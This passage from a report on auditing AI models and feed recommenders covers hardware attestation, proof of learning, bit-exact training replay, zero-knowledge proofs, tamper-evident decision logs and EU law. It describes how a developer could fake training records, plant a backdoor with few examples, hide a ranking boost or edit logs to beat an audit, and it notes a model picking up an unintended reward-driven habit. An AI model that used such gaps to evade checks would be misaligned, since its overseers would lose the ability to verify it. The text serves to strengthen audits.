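*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the audit inside such hardware. The company loads the model, the auditor loads the tests, and the hardware signs the results for a public registry. Users can then check that the model they are using is the one that passed. A leaderboard that worked this way would have tied the score of 1417 to the hash of Meta's experimental version, and anyone who downloaded Maverick could have seen that the hashes differed.

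The auditor has to trust the chip manufacturers and whoever has physical access to the servers. SecurityWeek reported that academic researchers with physical access had extracted the keys used for Intel, AMD and NVIDIA attestation. This is a serious weakness in an audit because the company being audited often owns the servers or rents them from a business partner.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two safeguards for the service's extension to Google's data centres in 2026, both meant to reduce dependence on any one supplier. Apple keeps a cryptographically verifiable ledger of the hardware in use, which allows new entries but no changes to old ones. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two independent vendors. Attestation can show that a server runs an approved program, but Apple still decides which programs to approve,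 and its devices accept no others.

A measurement taken at launch also leaves out whatever the program loads later. If xAI had run Grok on attested hardware in May 2025 but fetched the system prompt from a separate database, the measurement would have been the same before and after the unauthorised edit. To cover prompts, ranking weights and experiment arms, the measured program would have to hash each setting when loading it and report the hash, ideally in a tamper-evident log. The outside check of X that Musk promised would need this too, because X could run the published program with unpublished values.

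### Re-running part of the training

Even a perfect match between the audited checkpoint and the deployed one doesn't show how the developer trained the model. Proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, is meant to show this from saved checkpoints. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) explains that the developer hands over a series of checkpoints, a record of the data used between them and details such as the state of the training algorithm. The verifier picks a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and rejects the proof if the result differs too much from the developer's.

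Spot checks usually catch widespread fraud but often miss a small intervention. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the verifier repeats 50 chosen at random. The verifier has a better than 99% chance of repeating at least one falsified segment if the developer falsified 100, but only a 5% chance if the developer falsified one. The "too different" rule creates a second gap, because a verifier who tolerates small differences also tolerates small deliberate changes. Researchers have published several attacks in which a developer constructs a false record that passes the check.

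*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two defences. The developer must commit in advance to the random seed used in training, so it cannot search afterwards for a seed that makes a false record work. The verifier also checks for the temporary overfitting that models show on examples they have just seen. If a checkpoint shows none on data the developer says it has just used, the record is suspect. The paper's procedures caught every attack on proof of learning known at the time.

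Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) argue in *OPEN-1B* that these checks still cannot rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, because a developer can plant one with very few examples. To catch one, the verifier must get parameters that match the developer's bit for bit.

### Why two processors get different answers

Repeating a run exactly is difficult because computers round after almost every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums across thousands of parallel units, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders. In training, each step starts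 from the result of the last, so the differences carry forward.

The same problem arises when a model answers questions. According to *DiFR* (2025), the order of addition can depend on how many other requests the server is handling at that moment. An honest server may then give a different answer when an auditor repeats a question, even without random sampling. Newer software can remove this effect on fixed hardware, so the auditor can run the model once and require an exact match. *EigenAI* (2026) concludes that this works only if every machine uses the same chip architecture.

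Two other approaches deal with differences between chips. *Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a software library that performs each calculation in the same order on any hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor, without changing the GPU's software. It reproduced large matrix multiplications exactly, provided the verifier knew which GPU did the original calculation. Companies would probably accept Hawkeye more readily than RepOps, since it does not slow down their training.

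Donaghy and colleagues used RepOps to train a language model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. To make the run reproducible, they had to fix the order of sums, standardise how chips treat numbers very close to zero, generate the same random numbers on every machine, and supply the training data in an order that did not depend on how many GPUs were running. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step, so a person with a consumer GPU or a recent Mac can repeat any step and compare the result with the published hash.

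At about 4.7 million tokens per step, the run has roughly 85,000 steps, too many for one person to repeat. The plan is for many volunteers to check a few each. If they picked steps at random, they would need about a million checks on average to cover them all, so assigning the steps would be better.

On the cluster used for the run, exactness made training about five times slower than with standard software. The model was trained on a tenth as much data as a comparable open model and trails it on benchmarks. A leading company is unlikely to accept such slow training and weaker results for its main product.

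### Proofs that keep the parameters secret

Repeating a step requires the data and the parameters, which most companies won't hand over. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that it ran a particular computation without revealing the private numbers. The company first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and fixes the parameters without disclosing them. It then expresses the computation as a large set of equations and proves that it knows values satisfying them all. The auditor can check the proof in seconds or less, but producing it takes far longer.

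*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares the published systems. The table gives the largest model in that review for each type of proof, plus a figure for full training from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| What the proof shows | Largest model | Time to produce it |
|---|---|---|
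| A committed model processed 2,048 tokens correctly | 13 billion parameters | 13 minutes |
| A committed model produced a given answer (a system from the company Attestable) | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token |
| One fine-tuning step, changing only a small add-on to the model | 13 billion | About 4 minutes |
| One step of full training | VGG-11, an image network | About 15 minutes |
| One training example received the promised privacy protection | 11 million | Up to 8.5 seconds |
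| A committed model gets a stated score on 512 tokens chosen by the auditor | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations covered |

Proofs about a model's answers are now fast enough to consider for real products, at least for mid-sized open models, but proofs about its training are still too slow. At 249 seconds of proving per step, a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would need about 29 days on one GPU, and fine-tuning a small add-on is far easier to prove than training a whole model.

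Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by having the company prove the finished checkpoint's test score instead of proving facts about the run that produced it. The company commits to the checkpoint before the auditor chooses the test text, so it cannot adjust the model to suit the test. The proof uses a copy of the model with its parameters rounded to whole-number form, so an auditor would also need evidence that the served model behaves like that copy.

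If a company committed to its checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, it could prove the probabilities that each checkpoint assigns to two answers written by the auditor. The auditor could then apply the earlier formula for the implied reward without access to the parameters, which the formula otherwise requires.

Proofs can also cover the training data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a company commits to its data and parameters, proves that training on the data produced the parameters, and answers auditors' questions about both with more proofs. An auditor could find out how often a particular word appears in the data without reading the data.

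### What a valid proof leaves open

At their strongest, these methods can show that configuration C produced parameters P and that P is now running, but not that C describes in full which behaviour its reward models and data reward. If OpenAI had proved every step of GPT-5.4's training, the proof would have identified the Nerdy reward model by its hash and confirmed that training used its scores correctly, but GPT-5.4 would still have learned to mention goblins.

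An exact replay establishes which data went into the model. Donaghy and colleagues say it also lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present, but Engels and Nanda could not identify the examples that passed unwanted traits to Gemini, even though they could experiment on its training data. A proof of training also covers only the run it describes, so it would not show which versions a company rejected before launch or the metric it used to reject them.

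## Logs that would expose an unlisted objective

A company could prove that it ran the documented program with the documented parameters without showing why one post ranked above another. To learn why, an auditor needs a record of the individual decision. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) uses its title phrase for records that trace a decision back through the data and systems that fed into it, and forward to its effects. These records cover the choices people made while designing the system as well as those the system makes while running.

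Singh and colleagues describe two ways to capture such records. With disclosed provenance, developers write code that records whatever they consider important. With observed provenance, the platform the programs run on, such as the operating system, records the data that passes between them, whether or not the developers planned for it. An engineer who adds a secret boost to a feed is unlikely to log it, so disclosed provenance could miss what the auditor is looking for. Observed provenance is harder to evade, but it produces an enormous number of records and can't capture what employees intended. A compromise with little overhead is to log the score each time it passes from one component to the next. An unlogged boost will then show up as a score that is too high when it leaves the component that added the boost.

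### What to record about a feed

| Field | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Versions of the model, code and configuration | Find the documented formula that should apply |
| Experiment arm | Tell a temporary test from a general rule |
| Every candidate, with the source that supplied it | See which posts had a chance of appearing |
| Each prediction for each candidate | Recalculate the weighted sum |
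| Weights and multipliers, as applied to this request | Compare them with the published values |
| Score after each step | Find the step where an unexplained change occurs |
| Posts removed, with the rule responsible | Measure which authors or subjects a rule affects |
| Final order, as sent to the user's device | Check whether anything moved after ranking |

The log needs the actual weights, not just a version number. In X's 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found that the system that sets ranking parameters receives the reader's Premium status, so two people on the same version might have different weights. The log also needs Grok's labels from the time of ranking. X stores one set per post, but Grok might label the same post differently if an auditor ran it again.

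Recording the rule behind each removal should be easy, because X's code already labels some decisions with a reason. Onyx Digital Intelligence found, for example, that when the reply-spam detector skips a thread whose author has fewer than 1,000 followers, the reason given in the code is "low_blast_radius". A post may break several rules, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of X's August 2026 code, reports that the check ends at the first rule that drops the post, so a log would show only that rule.

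The log needs the final order of posts as well as their scores, because the feed can change after ranking. X selects 50 posts but shows only 35, to allow for removals, and its advertising system can then rearrange posts so that ads appear next to suitable ones. X may also reuse a reader's scored candidates for three minutes. The trace of a refreshed feed should therefore identify the request that produced the scores, or the auditor won't have the predictions used to rank the posts.

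### Recomputing a score

With these fields, an auditor can repeat the calculation and compare results. Take post A from the earlier examples, with a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply. X's August 2026 weights give it 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. The reader does not follow the author, so the documented formula multiplies this by 0.75, which gives 0.1125. Suppose the log records a final score of 0.1350. Then

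residual factor = logged score ÷ recomputed score = 0.1350 ÷ 0.1125 = 1.2

Something raised the score by 20%. Rounding can't explain it, because storing a prediction in two bytes changes it by about 0.05% at most.

Many early residuals will probably come from the auditor's own mistakes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists five adjustments that X makes after the weighted sum. One of them reduces repeated posts by the same author, so the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and so on down to 25%. An auditor who forgot this rule would find an unexplained factor of 0.625 throughout the feed. Another adjustment can lift one little-seen post by a small author to about the score of the posts in slots 15 and 16. Both adjustments depend on the other posts in the feed, so an auditor can't check a post's final score from that post's record alone.

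A single residual is also not enough to determine the form of the hidden rule, because multiplying 0.1125 by 1.2 gives the same result as adding 0.0225. A second post affected by the same rule, with a documented score of 0.30, would distinguish the two, because multiplication would raise the score to 0.36 and addition would raise it to 0.3225.

The auditor then looks for what the affected posts have in common. If 600 of 10,000 logged candidates have a residual factor of 1.2, and those 600 are the only ones that link to a particular shopping site, the auditor has found an unlisted rule, even without knowing who added it or why. The boost that Twitter reportedly gave Musk's tweets would have appeared in such a log as a factor of 1,000 on one author's posts.

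### Posts that lose out before ranking

Recomputed scores explain the order of the posts that reached the ranker, but not how those posts reached it. In *FunnelAudit*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this in recommenders they reconstructed using public datasets. In one version, nine retrieval routes each nominate up to 200 items, a fusion step keeps 200 in total, and a ranker shows the user the top ten.

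For one user, the film *Mary Poppins* came 15th and so did not appear. One of the routes had never nominated it, and switching that route off changed nothing. The researchers then tried switching off three other routes, which still left the film out. When they also switched off the route in question, the film rose to sixth, because that route had been supporting its competitors. If κ is the smallest number of other changes needed before a component makes the difference, the component's degree of responsibility is

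ρ = 1 ÷ (1 + κ)

Here κ is 3, so the route's responsibility is ¼. Such cases were typical. Across 258,809 recommendations and omissions, switching off one component at a time identified 0.36% to 7.45% of the responsible components, depending on the dataset and system.

To repeat this analysis, an auditor needs every route's list of nominations, not just the merged list of candidates. Those lists and the ranker's scores were enough for a separately written program to reproduce all 9,121,792 outcomes that Li and colleagues checked. Nine routes have only 2⁹ = 512 on-off combinations. The part of X's 2025 system that finds posts from outside a reader's network merges about 35 sources, which would have about 34 billion combinations, so an auditor of a real feed would have to choose which combinations to test.

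### Preferences inside the predictions

Recomputation checks how the system uses its predictions but can't show whether they are fair. Suppose X's model has learned to favour authors with the paid badge and raises both of post A's predicted chances by a fifth, to 0.24 and 0.012. The weighted sum is 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18, and 0.18 × 0.75 = 0.1350. The final score is the same as in the earlier example, but the documented formula now reproduces it exactly, so the residual factor is 1.

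If the log also records what users did next, the auditor can check whether the predictions came true. Engineers do this by dividing the number of clicks a model predicted by the number users made. *From Waste to Discovery* (Fan, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a study of the video feed on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, reports a ratio of 1.042 for videos in familiar categories and 1.147 for those in categories the user had not seen recently. The model overestimated unfamiliar categories by about 10% relative to familiar ones. No table of weights would show this advantage, which seems to have arisen without anyone choosing it.

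The same comparison would expose a model that overestimates replies to authors with the badge. If readers do reply to these authors more often, it would find nothing, even though the feed would still favour those authors. It also covers only posts that readers saw, since nobody can click on the rest. Bekavac and Mayer propose switching the badge on and off in the model's input, which would measure its effect in either case but requires an auditor to run the model as well as read its logs.

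### Chatbot answers

A chatbot's trace should include the full prompt text, the router's log, the checkpoint that answered, the sampling settings and everything the model received from tools or searches. A search tool that ranks sponsors' pages first could steer an answer without any change to the model or its prompt.

An auditor who has the checkpoint can calculate how probable each logged answer was, given everything the log lists as input, even though there is no scoring formula to recompute. The surprisal test for substituted models then measures how far the answers depart from what the logged input predicts. If the log is complete, the z-scores should average about zero for every kind of question. If the average is near zero in general but far from zero for questions about flights, the model probably received something that the log omits, such as an instruction to favour one airline.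 The test should be more sensitive here than for an outside auditor, who has to allow for a range of possible prompts and settings.

### Training runs and launch decisions

For reinforcement learning, the log should record the value of every reward signal for every response in each batch, the total reward used in training, and a hash of each reward model. The auditor can then compare the weighted sum of the listed signals with the total reward. Any difference could come from an unlisted signal. The values also show how widely each signal varied within a group of responses, and so how much it influenced training at that point.

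Logging ten signals per response at two bytes each takes only 2 GB for 100 million responses. The responses themselves take far more space, but at least a sample is worth keeping, because OpenAI compared saved outputs to find the reward behind its models' mentions of goblins. The log should also list every discarded example and the reason, since filtering out examples led Cursor's Composer to learn to make invalid tool calls.

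Data lineage records where each training example came from and how it was processed before training. For text written by a model, the record should identify the model and, ideally, the rewards it had been trained on. With such a record, an investigator could have traced the mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's supervised data back to an earlier model without searching for the word.

The experiment register should link to all of these logs. Every experiment arm that appears in a runtime trace should have an entry in the register, and an auditor can start by asking about any arm that lacks one. Fan and colleagues' account of a change at Taobao is close to what an entry should look like. The change brings back videos that the ranker scored highly but never showed. The account gives the share of traffic in each group, the length of the test, the metrics, and the results of two variants that did worse.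 The version Taobao adopted raised the number of new categories people saw by 3.47% and completed views by 2.62%. Inserting random unfamiliar videos instead produced no significant gain. An auditor can see from these results what Taobao was selecting for.

The metrics a company's code collects can be informative even without a register. The code Twitter published in March 2023 measured how often the service showed tweets from specific groups of users. CSMaP noted that Twitter had deleted that part from the public repository by the following day.

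### How much storage this takes

X's 2025 system gathered about 1,700 candidates per request and made 15 predictions for each. At two bytes per prediction, that is

1,700 × 15 × 2 = 51,000 bytes, or 51 kB

The August 2026 code makes about 60 predictions per post. The table also shows how much storage the model's inputs would need, assuming an invented figure of 1,000 two-byte values per candidate.

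| Contents of the log | One request | A billion requests | One in 1,000 of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 predictions per candidate | 51 kB | 51 TB | 51 GB |
| 60 predictions per candidate | 204 kB | 204 TB | 204 GB |
| 1,000 model inputs per candidate | 3.4 MB | 3.4 PB | 3.4 TB |

An eight-byte identifier for each candidate would add 13.6 kB per request, but a sample of one in 1,000 requests with all 60 predictions would still fit on an ordinary hard drive.

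Companies currently keep much less. Fan and colleagues say that industrial systems routinely discard the scores of items they don't show, and that keeping all of them would be infeasible. Taobao now saves the 200 highest-scoring unshown items per session, with their component scores, so that it can recommend them later. This has increased its total storage by only 0.46%. These logs would suit an auditor badly, because an item that a hidden rule had pushed down would be missing from the top 200.

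In *RecFlow*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a better sampling method for this purpose. They published logs from the video platform Kuaishou, whose system narrows 8,000 candidates to six in stages. For two weeks, they saved every video that reached the last three stages, plus 40 random rejects per request from each of two early stages. An auditor could use these logs to see where a video dropped out. The logs include positions but not predictions or scores, so nobody could recompute the ranking from them.

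A sample of logs, like spot checks of a training run, can miss a rule that affects very few requests. If a rule affects one request in 10 million, a sample of a million has about a 10% chance of including a request it affected.

### Stopping the company from editing its log

A company that finds an embarrassing residual could change the log before the auditor arrives. In a hash chain, every entry's hash also covers the one before it:

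hash of entry *n* = H(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

H is the hash function. Changing an old entry changes every later hash. If the company publishes the latest hash each day, anyone who saved yesterday's can detect changes to older entries.

*Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* points out that checking an entry in a simple chain is slow if billions of records have been added since. A Merkle tree avoids this problem by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing pairs of those hashes, until a single hash remains at the top. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that changing any record changes this top hash. To prove that one entry is among a billion, the company supplies about 30 hashes, or roughly 1 kB.

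Crosby and Wallach argue in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that the operator must be able to prove that an entry is still present and that today's log is consistent with what outsiders saw before. Their tree-based log handled more than 1,750 events per second, far more than the roughly 12 per second needed by a service that logs a million requests a day.

The company must also not know in advance which requests the auditor will see, or it could switch off a hidden rule for those. X's code can sort each pair of post and reader into one of 100 fixed groups for experiments. That would be a convenient way to choose a sample, but X could predict it. A safer method is to commit first and sample afterwards:

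1. The company saves a trace of every request and adds its hash to the tree.
2. At the end of the day, it publishes the top hash.
3. The auditor then announces a random number that selects one trace in 1,000.
4. The company hands over those traces and deletes the rest.

At a billion requests a day, the company would have to hold 51 TB overnight, or 204 TB with 60 predictions. It would also have to hash about 11,600 entries per second, which would require several logs like Crosby and Wallach's in parallel, or a faster one.

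Tamper evidence shows that nobody changed an entry after the company wrote it, but the entry could have been false from the start. A dishonest operator could record inflated predictions so that the documented formula yields the ranking users saw. To catch this, the auditor can rerun the model on the saved inputs for a few traces and compare the logged order with feeds that volunteers saved on their own phones. If secure hardware runs the ranking program, the attested program could also write the log.

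### Privacy and retention

A detailed trace of a feed reveals what a person read and how a model predicted they would respond. Singh and colleagues warn that provenance records can themselves be sensitive, and that companies will have to decide how long to keep them and who may see them.

Replacing names with codes only partly protects users' privacy. In Kuaishou's data, Li, Liu and colleagues added a large random number to each identifier, hashed the result, and included only users who had made their personal information public. They consider it nearly impossible to recover anyone's identity. But each user has the same code for all 37 days of viewing, so someone who knew a few of the videos a user had watched might be able to find the rest. An auditor recomputing scores rarely needs to link one person's requests, so each trace could have a new code.

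Deleting traces quickly protects users but can destroy the evidence. OpenAI published its explanation of the goblins about five months after the launch of GPT-5.1. If it had kept logs for only 30 days, it could not have checked the model's earliest answers. Data-protection law may also require a company to delete personal records, which seems to conflict with keeping a log that nobody can alter.

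The company can avoid the conflict by storing the traces outside the tree and putting only a hash of each trace, combined with a secret random number, in the tree. The random number stops people from testing guesses about the trace's contents. The company can later delete the trace and the number without changing the tree. An auditor could still confirm that an entry had existed, but not what it contained. The company could keep scores and rule names for years after deleting everything that identified the reader.

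### X's "Under the Hood" file

X offers some users a file of their visibility labels, which is a small part of such a record. During the pilot, users can download the file from the "Under the Hood" page only if their account is at least a year old and they posted at least 10 times in the previous month. The code that generates the file is public.

Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker, "Under the hood"* (2026) reproduces the contents of one file, which X generated on 8 August and which covers July 2026. Of the user's 383 posts, two (0.52%) had the label SPAM_HIGH_RECALL, meaning automated systems had flagged them as possible spam. The label's stated effect was to exclude them from recommendations to people who did not follow the author. The account itself had no labels.

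The file doesn't identify the two posts, so their author can't judge whether the label was a mistake. Roboin Blog suspects that X withholds this information to prevent abuse, which is plausible, since spammers could use it to learn what gets through. The file also gives no dates for the labels and no current data. Because it has no scores, it can't show how much a label reduced a post's reach or whether an unlabelled post lost points for another reason. For example, if the spam detector caught a reply, the file could include the label in its count but wouldn't show that the reply scored zero.

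Users also cannot tell from the file why particular posts appear in their feeds, because it covers only the posts they wrote.

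## What the law makes companies record and show

X chose to offer its file of visibility labels and could withdraw it. An auditor usually needs legal backing to get a record that a company would rather not produce. Two European Union laws provide some of that backing. The AI Act makes some developers write down what their systems are designed to optimise for, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) makes large platforms explain their recommenders and pay for a yearly audit. Neither law requires a log of predictions, weights and scores that would let an auditor recompute a ranking.

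### The optimisation clause in the AI Act

Annex IV of the AI Act lists the technical documentation that the developer of a high-risk system must prepare. According to the European Commission's *Annex 4*, the documentation must cover "what the system is designed to optimise for", how relevant the parameters are, and any trade-offs the developer made to comply with the Act. Annex XI has nearly the same clause for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and also requires information about the training data.

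The clause is about design, so a truthful answer can leave out behaviour that nobody intended, such as GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins. The annexes also set no level of detail for the answer, and they don't define "parameters". Nobody could describe the relevance of billions of learned numbers one by one, so developers have to decide which settings to describe.

Annex IV applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit or law enforcement. The European Parliament proposed in 2023 to add the recommenders of the largest social media platforms to this category, but the final Act left them out. Neither X's feed nor ChatGPT in ordinary use counts as high-risk.

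Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For other systems, it does not mention intermediate scores, the weights in force, the experiment arm or the options the system did not choose. A hiring system's log could show when it ranked 200 applicants without showing why one of them came last. Companies must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

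The Act gives the public no right to see the documentation. According to Hogan Lovells' *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers*, the documentation is mainly meant to demonstrate compliance and to inform national authorities and the businesses that deploy the system. Authorities can demand a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other tests have proved insufficient. Providers of general-purpose models must give regulators the Annex XI file on request. Companies that build products on these models get a shorter set of information under Annex XII, which need not include what the model is designed to optimise.

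A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before most of those duties would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates for high-risk systems below come from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

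| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Annex XI documentation for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Annex IV documentation and Article 12 logs for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| The same for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

High-risk systems put on the market before their compliance date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. So in December 2026, only the Annex XI version of the optimisation clause applies.

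### What the Digital Services Act requires of recommenders

The DSA covers feeds like X's. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach 10% of the EU population each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Under Article 27, a platform's terms and conditions must describe the main parameters of its recommender in plain language, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

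A company can explain why one signal counts for more than another without disclosing the weights. X could say, for example, that a likely reply counts for more than a likely like because replies show that a post has started a conversation. That would have been true in both 2023 and August 2026, although the weights from those two dates rank posts A and B from the earlier example in opposite orders.

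Regulators can ask for much more. Under Article 40(3) they can require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. The Commission can also inspect a company's premises, order access to its databases and algorithms, and appoint outside experts. In January 2025 it told X to hand over internal documents about its recommender and recent changes to it, and to preserve records of further changes until the end of that year. Such a preservation order can give investigators something close to a configuration history, but only from the day they request it.

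Some of these rules will soon apply to ChatGPT. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use its search function. The extra obligations, including audits and data access, start in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission disagrees, the audits may largely exclude the reward signals that shape ordinary conversations.

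### How auditors tested Article 27

Article 37 requires each very large platform to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (DSA Observatory, 2025) points out that the DSA doesn't define terms such as "most significant", so platforms supplied many of the definitions for their own first audits. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) found that TikTok took "main parameters" to mean broad categories of signals, Snap took it to mean the primary factors determining the output, and Google and X left it undefined. A platform can easily meet the requirement to disclose its main parameters if it defines them broadly enough.

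The table combines Chapman's account of the first round, published in late 2024, with the account by Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues in *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026).

| Platform | What the auditor reported |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Compared recommendations before and after changing a user's options, and concluded that the options influenced the main parameters |
| Facebook and Instagram | Checked that users could easily find and change their recommender option |
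| Pinterest | Examined model documentation and code to see whether opting out of profiling affected the main parameters |
| Snapchat | Took a sample of recommenders and checked that Snap had tested and approved them under its own policies |
| TikTok | Could not get enough evidence to tell whether users' choices had the right effect throughout the year |
| X | Could not carry out the planned testing because it lacked the necessary resources |

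Most of these checks concern the controls offered to users, so they could show that a switch works but not that the list of parameters is complete. An auditor could have done everything in the YouTube row and still missed a boost like the one Twitter reportedly gave Musk's tweets, because the boost would have applied both before and after the user changed an option. Chapman also found little discussion of platform data in the reports, and asked whether the auditors had considered predictions, scores or weights at all.

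The auditors followed ISAE 3000, a general assurance standard, and used methods from financial auditing: inspecting records, watching procedures, interviewing staff, confirming facts with third parties and repeating procedures. These methods suit financial records better than a recommender that retrains continuously. Solarova and colleagues noticed that TikTok's auditor, KPMG, reached a negative conclusion after admitting the limits of its evidence, while YouTube's auditor, EY, reached a positive one without saying how much the options changed the feed. If that pattern holds, an auditor's admission that its evidence is weak hurts a platform more than the weak evidence itself.

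The explanations that platforms give users are poor evidence too. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34% of the videos it showed these accounts, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked only that an explanation was present and easy to understand would have passed these explanations.

Results improved in the second round. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 reports and counts no negative opinions on recommenders, compared with 13% to 25% the year before, depending on the provision. (KPMG also writes that about half of the services moved from "negative" to "positive with comments", which is hard to reconcile with those percentages.) But many platforms still gave too little detail about how they weight and prioritise parameters. Those details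 are most of what an auditor of objectives needs, and a platform could evidently leave them vague without receiving a negative opinion.

The overall verdicts are even less informative. In the same round, 19 of the 23 services got a negative overall opinion, although only 6% of opinions on individual obligations were negative. This is because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative, according to Google's summary of its own audit. Google's five services had 352 obligations in total, or about 70 each. If a service had an independent 6% chance of failing each one, it would have about a 1% chance of passing them all.

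Who audits a platform may also matter, since the platform chooses and pays the auditor. In the first round, X was the only company with negative opinions on systemic risk. It then replaced its auditor, FTI, with BDO. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) examines this change. KPMG found that X had no negative opinions on any individual obligation in the next round. X may have improved, or BDO may have been easier to satisfy, but the published opinions alone don't show which.

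Platforms' published risk assessments give outsiders little evidence, though the confidential annexes may hold better evidence. The campaign groups Liberties and EPD reviewed the published assessments and called recommenders the "least assessable" part, because the reports lacked baseline metrics and amplification rates. Scott and Jahangir (2026) surveyed the third round in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on 1 December, when reports were still coming out. Child safety and generative AI dominated the assessments they read.

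### The first researchers to ask

Since 29 October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to request data that platforms don't publish under Article 40(4). According to Ohme and Seiling (2026) in *Finally, Access*, this includes records such as exposure logs, which show what users saw. Access to source code is less certain. Bekavac and Mayer note that the article neither names nor excludes it. A researcher who wants ranking weights would have to argue that they are necessary for studying a systemic risk, such as harm to elections or to children.

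By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and nobody had received data, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). One team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened and waited until 19 February 2026 for an answer. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that the application failed on five of seven criteria. Among other things, the team had not proved that its members were vetted researchers or that it could keep the data secure.

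In one early request, AlgorithmWatch is seeking data on how many people still visit websites after Google shows them an AI-written summary. A full answer would measure the effect on visits but would not show whether Google had tuned the summaries to keep people on its own pages. A large fall in visits would still be a good reason to ask for the launch metrics.

### The fine on X and the cases about feeds

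In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the DSA. The decision concerned a paid blue badge that the Commission considered deceptive, gaps in X's public archive of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers who wanted publicly available data. It did not concern how X ranks posts or order X to disclose any weights.

The part of the decision about researchers, which accounted for €40 million of the fine, still helps auditors who work from outside. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* describes how X read the eligibility rules too narrowly, set tight quotas and prohibited scraping. Under the decision, a platform cannot ban such scraping by contract or use prices to restrict research, according to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*. This protects the collection of outputs,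 though what outputs can reveal is limited.

The Commission examined X's recommender in a separate investigation, which it widened in January 2026 to cover the move to ranking by Grok. In February, as part of a case on addictive design, it told TikTok to adapt its recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). In July it reached preliminary findings on Instagram and Facebook that covered personalised recommendations (MediaPost, *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act*, 2026).

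The Commission's case against TikTok, announced on 6 November 2026, comes closest to addressing an objective function. The Commission preliminarily found that the For You feed draws people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos about sadness, self-harm or body image. Officials want TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want and to stop relying on viewing time (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can contest them before a final decision.

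Investigators used TikTok's internal documents and data and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that, according to one official, the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is believable for a case about harm, which concerns the feed's effects on people, but it will be less true of the remedy. If TikTok removed viewing time from its formula but kept another prediction that rises and falls with it, the feed might hardly change, and only someone who could see the formula and the predictions would know why.

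Martin also describes an internal TikTok review, revealed by Bloomberg, about a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. He had been in a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A general description of the feed could have mentioned the protection accurately without revealing that about one user in ten didn't have it. Article 27 does not require platforms to disclose the groups in their experiments.

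In September the Commission proposed a KIDS Act that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Under a literal reading of "solely", a platform could comply by adding a survey-based prediction with a tiny ranking weight. Regulators would therefore need the weights and the typical spread of each prediction to tell a real change from a token one.

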